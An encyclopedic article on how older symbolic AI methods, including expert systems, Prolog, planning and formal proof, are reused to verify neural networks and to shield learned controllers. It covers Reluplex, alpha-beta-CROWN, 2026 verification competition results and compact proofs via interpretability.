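# Older AI Methods Reused to Check, Constrain and Explain Learned Systems

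## Symbolic AI and why its methods are being used as checks

Symbolic AI is artificial intelligence that people build from explicit symbols, rules and logic that a person can read. Learned systems, such as neural networks and language models, instead get their behaviour from training on data. From the 1950s into the 1980s, many researchers expected symbolic methods to produce intelligent machines, and they placed most of their hope in expert systems, logic programming, automated planning and automated proof. Most of the field later moved to learning. Engineers now use the older methods to check a learned system's outputs, restrict its actions or give a readable account of its decisions.

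Symbolic systems and neural networks differ in whether their smallest parts have a known meaning. Platzer (2024) points out in *Intersymbolic AI* that each operator in a logical formula has its own meaning, and that the formula's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. Nobody can say what a single weight in the middle of a neural network means.

### Expert systems

An expert system draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders have collected from specialists. The hope was that a computer could reproduce a specialist's skill by running these rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives some of MYCIN's rules in English. One is roughly this: if the identity of the organism is uncertain, and the organism is gram-negative,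 rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. "Strongly suggestive" stood for 0.8 on a scale from -1 to +1. MYCIN worked backwards through such rules. To find the organism's class, it looked up every rule with a conclusion about class, tested each rule's conditions, and prompted the doctor for any fact it needed that only the doctor had.

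Expert systems worked well within their subjects. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about level with experts in bacterial disease. XCON succeeded in industry, choosing the components for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It had about 2,500 rules and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986.

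MYCIN's developers never tested it on the hospital wards, as they had first intended, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), the last chapter of their book about the project, calls the acquisition of knowledge "the critical bottleneck" in building such systems. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a previous chapter, the problem was already obvious with DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. Its first version had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function, so adding a new element meant writing new code. Keeping MYCIN's rules separate from its code helped, and the system grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978, but specialists still mostly needed a trained intermediary to turn what they knew into rules. When two specialists thought in different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them. The best remedy it found was to put one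 person, a "czar", in charge of consistency.

The second weakness was brittleness, McCarthy's word for programs that are hard to extend and usually don't warn the user when a case is outside their scope. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy points out that this would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN also accepted a sample of amniotic fluid that McCarthy once entered for a male patient.

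### Logic programming

In the early days of AI, John McCarthy proposed writing a system's knowledge in a formal language and having one general-purpose algorithm work out from it what to do. The main attraction, according to Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI*, is that outsiders can read this knowledge and improve the system by adding statements to it. Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and his colleagues in Marseille first completed in 1972, turned this idea into a practical programming language. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine finds answers using resolution, a rule of inference that Alan Robinson published in 1965.

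Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, use a two-line program as their test of whether a system counts as Prolog at all:

```
append([], X, X).
append([H | X], Y, [H | Z]) :- append(X, Y, Z).
```

The first line means that joining the empty list to X gives X. The second means that if joining X to Y gives Z, then joining a list with first element H and remainder X to Y gives a list that starts with H and continues with Z. The program does not fix which arguments are inputs. Given [1, 2] and [c, d], Prolog returns [1, 2, c, d]. Given only the result [1, 2], Prolog returns all three ways to split that list: the empty list and [1, 2], then [1] and [2], then [1, 2] and the empty list.

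Prolog finds these answers by trying rules from top to bottom and going back to the last choice when a path fails. This search may never end. Suppose one city is reachable from another if there is a direct flight, or a flight to a third city from which it is reachable. If there are flights both ways between Paris and Rome but none to Oslo, a search for a route from Paris to Oslo alternates between Paris and Rome forever. Datalog, a simpler logic programming language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones, avoids this problem. It leaves out nested structures such as lists, so a finite set of records yields only finitely many new facts, and a suitable evaluator always stops. This restriction makes Datalog much less useful as a general programming language, but it is worth accepting when every query must get an answer.

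The largest investment in logic programming was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build large parallel computers for AI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total investment as ¥54.15 billion and the staff as around 100 young engineers. Parallel execution was hard to combine with Prolog's backtracking to earlier choices, so the project moved to a language that commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds. Körner and colleagues think the change sacrificed an essential part of Prolog's elegance and arguably reduced the project's impact, though they credit the project with many results in parallel computing.

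Sources disagree about whether the project's failure caused Prolog's decline. *The socio-historical trajectory of Prolog* (Fichen, 2024) found that the number of publications on Prolog rose and fell with the perceived state of the project, even though only a small fraction of them dealt with fifth-generation computers. The essay *Why did Prolog lose steam?* suggests a larger cause: Prolog's "declarative lunch was partly eaten", presumably by database languages and other tools in which a programmer states what is wanted and leaves the method to the machine. Fichen's correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, because Prolog was strongest in expert systems and databases, and a decline in expert systems alone might have produced much the same curve.

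### Automated planning

Given a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, a planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, treated this as an application of theorem proving. They described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it, and its effects, which hold after it. For a robot with a gripper, "pick up block A" requires an empty gripper and nothing on top of A. Afterwards the gripper holds A, and A is no longer on the table. PDDL, the standard planning language, still describes actions this way. A set of such descriptions is a simple world model, meaning a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

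Researchers hoped to build a single program that could plan in any setting once someone had described that setting to it. One obstacle was the number of plans to search. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps and 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty. Planners use rules of thumb to skip most of these, but how well the rules work varies a great deal from problem to problem. The other obstacle was writing the descriptions. No list of preconditions for an action such as moving a block can cover everything that could go wrong, because somebody may, for example, have glued the block to the table.

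### Automated proof and program verification

Automated proof is the oldest of the four. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems. Platzer gives a simple example of deduction: if it rains, the road is wet; the road is not wet; therefore it is not raining. A prover that works by resolution reaches this conclusion by assuming the opposite, that it is raining. The road would then be wet, which contradicts the observation, so the assumption is false. The same reasoning is valid whatever "rain" and "wet" stand for.

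In the late 1960s Cordell Green showed how to extend the same machinery to answering questions, forming plans and writing programs, and for a while proof seemed like a possible method for reasoning in general. One difficulty was that resolution, which finds a proof in ordinary predicate logic whenever one exists, may run forever when none does. Even in much weaker logics, the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The other difficulty was common sense. People conclude from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, unless they know that Tweety is a penguin. Platzer adds an exception to that exception, a penguin with a jet pack. Classical logic does not easily handle conclusions that new information can overturn.

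Formal verification applies automated proof to software and hardware. It proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise formal statement of what the system must or must not do, in every case the specification covers. For example, the specification for a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, might require the result to be at least a and at least b. With 32-bit numbers there are about 18 quintillion pairs to test, while a proof needs only two cases, a ≥ b and a < b. However, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can represent also meets this specification. Excluding that program requires adding that the result equals a or b.

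### What learning displaced, and what it left in place

Belle quotes Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who call machine learning "the only viable approach" to AI in complicated real-world environments. Belle also quotes Terrence Sejnowski, who explains why. The early hand-made vision programs worked on blocks with identical paint under fixed lighting, but they did not carry over to real scenes with their many shapes and surfaces. No one managed to write down what a wet road looks like in a photograph, but a network can learn it from enough examples. Platzer adds that more computing power tends to improve a learned model, whereas a proof search with the wrong strategy stays stuck however long it runs.

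Learning has its own typical failure, which Platzer illustrates with the same road. If every rainy picture in the training set was taken at night and every dry one by day, the network may learn to recognise night instead of rain. It will still classify all its training pictures correctly, and validating it on pictures set aside from the same collection won't expose the mistake.

Symbolic methods remained in use in other areas after they lost their standing as the way to build intelligent machines. Belle lists databases, planning, constraint solving and verification among the areas that still rest on logic. Chip designers continued to prove circuits correct. Platzer's examples include ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where verification work produced safety proofs and also found bugs, and Java's standard library, where errors were found and repaired through verification. The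 seL4 operating-system kernel has a machine-checked proof. Planning researchers have held an international competition since 1998, and the 2023 edition had a record five tracks. Several Prolog systems are still under active development.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The main argument for bringing these methods back starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a university must place 20 exams in 5 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 5<sup>20</sup> ways to assign the exams, about 95 trillion. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups, but for some enrolments the search can still take extremely long. A program can check a finished timetable almost instantly, because there are only 190 pairs of exams. For each pair in the same slot, it searches the enrolment list for a student who takes both. If it finds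 no such student for any pair, the timetable has no clashes.

A timetable can be checked in the same way whether it came from an experienced administrator, a neural network that nobody understands or a random number generator. So a method that is far too weak to produce good behaviour may still be strong enough to test it. Finding a twenty-step plan, for example, may mean searching among 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, but to check the plan a program only has to go through the steps in order, confirm each action's preconditions, update the situation and see whether the goal holds at the end. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a formal proof without needing the ingenuity that went into finding it.

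MYCIN's own developers took an early step toward using rules as checks. Doctors disliked typing 50 or 60 answers into a machine that then told them what to do. For ONCOCIN, a later medical system, the developers therefore tried what they called a critiquing model, in which the doctor enters a treatment plan and the program interrupts only if it rates the plan as significantly inferior to its own. The rules no longer had to lead the consultation, but ONCOCIN still needed enough medical knowledge to form a recommendation for comparison. A checker for drug allergies needs far less: the prescription, the patient's record and a table of which drugs belong to which group.

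Someone has to supply the rule to check against, a step the argument leaves out. The timetable program would pass a schedule that gives one student five exams in a single day, because it has no rule against that. If the enrolment list is out of date, it will pass real clashes too. For many things that people want from a learned system, such as a fair summary or sensible medical advice, nobody has a rule that a program could apply. Formalisation, the translation of a statement or rule from ordinary language into a formal one, takes manual effort, which Platzer counts among the standing weaknesses of symbolic AI. A similar bottleneck held up expert systems. The problem is smaller for a checker, which may need only a few conditions where an expert system needed hundreds of rules, but the checker will miss any fault those conditions don't cover.

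The advantage also shrinks when the check has to cover every answer a system could give instead of just one. Checking this timetable for clashes means examining 190 pairs. Checking that a timetabling program will never produce a clash means looking for a counterexample among all the enrolment lists it could receive, which is again an explosive search. A proof would make the checking easy again, but a person or a program would first have to find it.

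### Checking, constraining and explaining

A learned system that proposes prescriptions can be checked, constrained or explained. A check accepts or rejects the system's finished proposal, for instance by comparing the drug with the patient's allergies. A constraint limits what the system can propose. For example, before the system chooses, a program might remove from the list every drug to which the patient is allergic. An explanation describes the choice in terms a person can follow, without changing it, perhaps as a rule that the system nearly always picks a certain drug for adults with a certain infection and no allergy.

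Checks and constraints overlap. A runtime monitor watches a system as it runs and either reports steps that break a rule, which is only a check, or blocks them, which is also a constraint. Engineers can also apply constraints during training by adding a penalty whenever the network's output breaks a logical formula. Belle finds that in most of the published experiments this works much better than relying on the training data alone. However, a penalty only discourages violations, and only some of the network designs Belle describes rule them out completely.

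Explanation has a longer and more difficult history. When MYCIN requested information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted the request. A second WHY displayed the rule behind that one, and HOW displayed the rules that had established a fact. These displays were faithful in the strict sense that the program had used those rules, but they were not always instructive. The developers had assumed that a rule base good enough to solve cases would be good enough to teach students. When they built a tutoring program on it, they found that the rules left out the medical reasons behind them. With a neural network, even faithfulness is in doubt, because any readable rules come from a later attempt to describe a computation that did not use them.

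### Terms for judging a guarantee

A checker is sound if it never approves something that breaks the specification. A program that examines only the first 15 of a timetable's 20 exams is unsound, because it can approve a clash among the last five. A checker is complete if it settles every case, given enough time. A checker that correctly examines timetables of up to 100 exams and returns "unknown" for larger ones is sound but incomplete. Soundness usually matters more for safety, but users soon switch off a checker that returns "unknown" for most real cases.

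Many checkers rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Suppose a shop's software takes 20 per cent off a price and then another 5 euros, and the rule is that no customer ever gets a negative price. To check the rule, one asks the solver whether any price p, zero or more, makes 0.8p − 5 less than zero. One such price is p = 6, which gives −0.20 euros. If the shop limits the discount to items that cost at least 10 euros, the solver finds that the constraints cannot all hold, which proves that no price breaks the rule. For some kinds of arithmetic no solver can settle every question, so it may return "unknown".

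Rules about behaviour often concern the order of events, and temporal logic, a logic for statements about order and time, can express them. A typical formula is "No payment before approval". The sequence request, approval, payment satisfies it, while request, payment, approval breaks it. The formula also allows any number of payments after a single approval, which its author probably did not intend. A monitor can never detect a violation of "Every request eventually gets a reply" while the system is still running, because the reply may still come, so a useful monitor needs a deadline.

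All such guarantees depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the specification and the model of the world. For the exam timetable, the trusted base consists of the checking program, the clash rule, the enrolment list and the computer that runs the check. It does not include whatever produced the timetable, which makes this approach attractive for learned systems, because nobody can vouch for their internal workings.

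Engineers can sometimes make a trusted base smaller by proving part of it correct. Most Prolog compilers translate programs into instructions for an abstract machine that David H. D. Warren designed in 1983. In 1995 Egon Börger and Dean Rosenzweig published a proof that this translation is correct, and in 1998 Gerhard Schellhorn and Wolfgang Ahrendt verified the proof by machine. Prolog users no longer have to trust the translation scheme without proof, but they must still trust the program that verified the proof and the code of their compiler.

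## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained neural network is a long but fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so in principle one can prove something about its output for every input in a region, including untested ones. Such a proof takes a lot of computation because it has to rule out a bad output for every possible input, as does a proof that a timetabling program never produces a clash. Most of the research has gone into reducing the search this requires.

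### One question for a solver

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. A very common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Solvers handle the weighted sums easily because they are linear equations. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, active when the total is positive and inactive when it is negative.

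Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The claim is that its output y never exceeds 1.5. To prove this, one asks a solver whether all of the following can hold at once:

```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1     (the input region)
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)          (the network)
h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
y  > 1.5                    (the forbidden output)
```

Any solution is a counterexample, an input that produces the forbidden output. If no solution exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

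The crudest method is to try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve the linear problem each one leaves. This example has four combinations, and none allows y to exceed 1. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, which is too many to check.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these combinations by extending simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The extended algorithm gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first, the output value need not match what the ReLU would produce from the input value. The algorithm then repairs broken constraints one at a time.

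In a small example from Katz and colleagues, the network's output equals its input, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, so one of the hidden units must output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 as well, and the network's input has to rise with it. Every constraint now holds, so the algorithm has found a solution without trying the two cases of a ReLU separately. It splits a ReLU into its cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that after they split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the limits on the rest were tight enough to settle them all.

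The method was tested on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's lookup table of manoeuvres took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

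Reluplex answered all eight easy trial questions within a four-hour limit, while the best of four general SMT solvers answered two. It also proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft straight ahead. Proving one property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining four.

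Another property was false for 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The solver's answer was correct, but the property was stricter than necessary.

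Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. All progress since Reluplex has been on the cases that come up in practice.

### Bounds and branching

Bound propagation computes limits for each layer of the network in turn, starting from the limits of the input region. In the example, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, because the intervals don't record how the two units are related. h1 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and then h2 is 0.

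Branching restores the connection by dividing the inputs into those with x1 ≥ x2 and those with x1 ≤ x2. If x1 ≥ x2, then x2 − x1 is never positive, so h2 is 0 and y equals h1, which is at most 1. If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which is also at most 1, so the claim holds for all inputs. Branch and bound repeats this process. It computes bounds for each piece of the input region, drops the pieces where the bounds prove the claim, and splits the rest until no pieces remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

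The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), needs fewer splits because it works with straight lines instead of plain intervals. For totals between −1 and 1, a ReLU never rises above the line that runs from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. This gives two limits:

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

Adding the lines cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without a split. A stricter claim, such as y ≤ x1 + x2, still needs a split, because when both inputs are 0 the lines allow y to be 1, but the claim requires it to be 0. After the split, the case where x1 ≥ x2 is easy to prove, since y is then x1 − x2, which cannot be more than x1 + x2.

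The α in the name stands for slopes that the program can adjust. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, so it is a valid lower bound. Some slopes give much tighter results than others, and the program adjusts them step by step with gradient ascent to tighten the results, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

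*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to use each split to tighten the bounds without calling a slow linear-programming solver. Suppose the program is working on the half of the square where x1 ≥ x2 and is computing an upper limit for x2 − x1. Over the whole square, the limit is 1. In this half, x1 − x2 is never negative, so the program can add β(x1 − x2), for any β ≥ 0, and an upper limit for the total will also be valid for x2 − x1. With β = 1, the total is 0 everywhere, so the limit drops from 1 to 0. The program is complete if it runs to the end. If someone stops it early, its bounds are still valid but may be too loose to prove the claim.

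A 2025 addition to the method cuts away parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample. This reduced the running time by more than half on one family of control problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the field's annual contest. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportionate share. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

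| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
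| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Two people at Stony Brook University used the agent to produce it in two months. Vibecheck finished within 3 per cent of a verifier built on years of published research, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results.

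α,β-CROWN solved about 94 per cent of all instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The other 11 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | α,β-CROWN unsolved | Vibecheck solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 55.5% |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | 60 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 79.0% |
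| Traffic signs | 45 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 84.4% | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 89.0% |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Image generators | 21 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Hidden counterexamples | 60 | 98.3% | 1.7% (a wrong answer) | 88.3% |
| Power-grid predictions | 69 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 95.7% |
| Indoor camera movements | 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

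People chose the instances for their difficulty, so these shares do not give the odds of verifying an arbitrary network. The vision-transformer set, for example, leaves out everything that an older method could prove. An instance also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any network robust.

The classifiers trained to be verifiable give a better idea of how much computation verification takes. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 60,000 questions in the full set behind that benchmark and still left 5 per cent unresolved. The training also reduces accuracy. One of these networks labels 57 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the verifier can prove for only 35 per cent that the correct label survives changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel.

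### Aircraft, photographs and sentences

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have become routine. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit for each instance, and α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds. These networks have only about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and five inputs. More importantly, each input has a meaning, so an engineer can write a property about the actual task, such as what to advise when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

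α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 instances for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. But each instance only tests whether the label of a single photograph can change if someone alters certain pixels by a limited amount. Many ReLUs stay in one case within such a small region, which keeps the search manageable. The proof applies only to that photograph. It can't show that the network recognises dogs, because nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of a dog.

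The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language models. Its classifiers decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, or whether a message is a medical query. A language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier receives 30 such numbers. The designers made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it. They then drew the smallest box that contains all the variants' embeddings. The property to prove is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

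α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. So about 61 per cent of the claims were false, although the designers had trained the classifiers specifically to withstand such changes. It is hard to say how much this matters in use. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The proofs have the opposite gap, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. They also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and leave out the far larger language model that computes the embeddings.

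In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the distance between the properties people care about and the numbers a solver works on the "embedding gap". Their tool closes it for a simulated car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A network steers the car using its current and previous sensor readings. The engineer writes the requirement in metres. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. The tool translates this into two solver questions, one of which contains the line 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75, which is hard to check by eye against the original requirement. Once a solver shows that neither question has a solution, a proof assistant uses the result to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind shifts by no more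 than 1 unit at a time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

Unlike most results in this field, the car's guarantee is about an outcome in the world. It still depends on the simplified model of the road, the wind and the car, and on the network being small enough to verify.

### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

Many verifiers prove claims about exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0 instead of 1. A running network can therefore violate a bound that holds in exact arithmetic. The verifier Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and reset their equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". PyRAT's developers claim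 that PyRAT is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not count the counterexample against tools that had reported a proof. They computed these outputs with one fixed version of a standard program, which also rounds.

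Ordinary bugs are a larger problem. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 came from safeNLP, where it scored −3,270 points despite answering 89 per cent of the instances correctly. Wrong answers include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes its bad result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received full points for 204 of them. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a real advantage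 there, but the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the rest may not expose an unsound verifier.

Two benchmarks test the verifiers. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The other consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and SuperSimple got 14 of its 100 instances wrong. A more thorough remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program could check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

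### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

α,β-CROWN needs no idea of how a network arrives at its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to get shorter proofs by working this out first. Mechanistic interpretability, the field in their title, takes a trained network apart to find the procedure that its weights carry out.

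Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. A transformer's attention mechanism decides how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models, increasing a number by 1 multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number got most of the weight and the model copied it to the output.

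There are only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This takes roughly 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention mechanism, which forms a weighted average of its inputs. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequences that combine them. This proof takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Gross and colleagues used more of what they knew about the models to cut the proof to 2<sup>21</sup> operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent, and some variants of the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

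The guarantee weakens because an explanation never fits the weights exactly. In the explanation, for example, attention depends only on the size of a number, but the real weights also contain small irregularities. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Over several steps of the calculation, this worst-case error grew to many times the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, the problem will be worse in deep networks, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

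Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee is a minimum for average accuracy. It allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the possible inputs, although the models actually got about 13,000 wrong. It also doesn't identify which inputs produce wrong answers. ACAS Xu's engineers get a stronger guarantee, because they can rule out a particular bad advisory for every input in a region.

The method may be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses it this way. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns the best performance it can guarantee, which is higher when the explanation is more accurate. The paper also lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

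### The distance to a frontier language model

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and they classify small pictures correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, but α,β-CROWN still could not answer 38.5 per cent of the questions. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many. NeuralSAT's developers published a paper in 2026 on a method intended for large GPT models, but the competition's benchmarks included no such model. The dispute over whether frontier models are too large to verify belongs with the proposals to guarantee whole AI systems.

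Faster solvers would not remove the other two obstacles. One is choosing the input region, the set of inputs that the proof covers. For a photograph, an obvious choice is all the pictures in which each pixel differs only slightly. Prompts have no obvious equivalent, since changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning. Checking all prompts one by one is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens.

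The other obstacle is defining the forbidden output. The rule "never advise 'clear of conflict' here" can be written as a comparison of five scores, but there is no such formula for "never say anything harmful", because whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Engineers could train a second network to recognise harmful text and prove that the language model never produces anything it flags, but the second network would miss some harmful text, so the proof would not rule out harm. Engineers can often state precisely which actions a system must not take, however, and a separate monitor can block those actions even if nobody has verified the network.

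## Shields that correct a learned controller

Engineers can check each action a network chooses before a machine carries it out, instead of verifying the network itself. The check needs a rule, a model of how actions change the surroundings, and a safe action to substitute for a bad one. A shield is a runtime monitor computed automatically from the rule and the model. Most shields are for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is useful during training as well as afterwards, because an agent may otherwise have to crash many times to learn that crashing is bad.

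### How to compute a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) took the idea from earlier work on monitors for conventional control systems and adapted it to learning agents. In one of their examples, an agent decides when to let water into a hot-water tank.

In a smaller version of the tank, the level must stay between 1 and 9 units. In each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 units and a closed valve removes 0 or 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least two steps. The engineer begins by writing these rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and XX means "two steps from now":

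```
G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9)
G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open)
G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed)
```

The next part is the model, which here only lists the possible changes in level. It needs no probabilities because the method assumes the surroundings always produce the worst possible change.

A program then works backwards from the forbidden levels. Each state records the level, whether the valve is open or closed, and whether the valve is free to change or must stay as it is for one more step. With nine permitted levels, there are 36 states. Three of them are dangerous. At level 8 or 9, a valve that must stay open could push the level to 10 or more. At level 1, a valve that must stay closed could let it fall to 0. The program looks for further states in which every available choice could lead to one of these three. It finds none, so it stops. From any of the other 33 states, the agent can stay within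 the rules forever.

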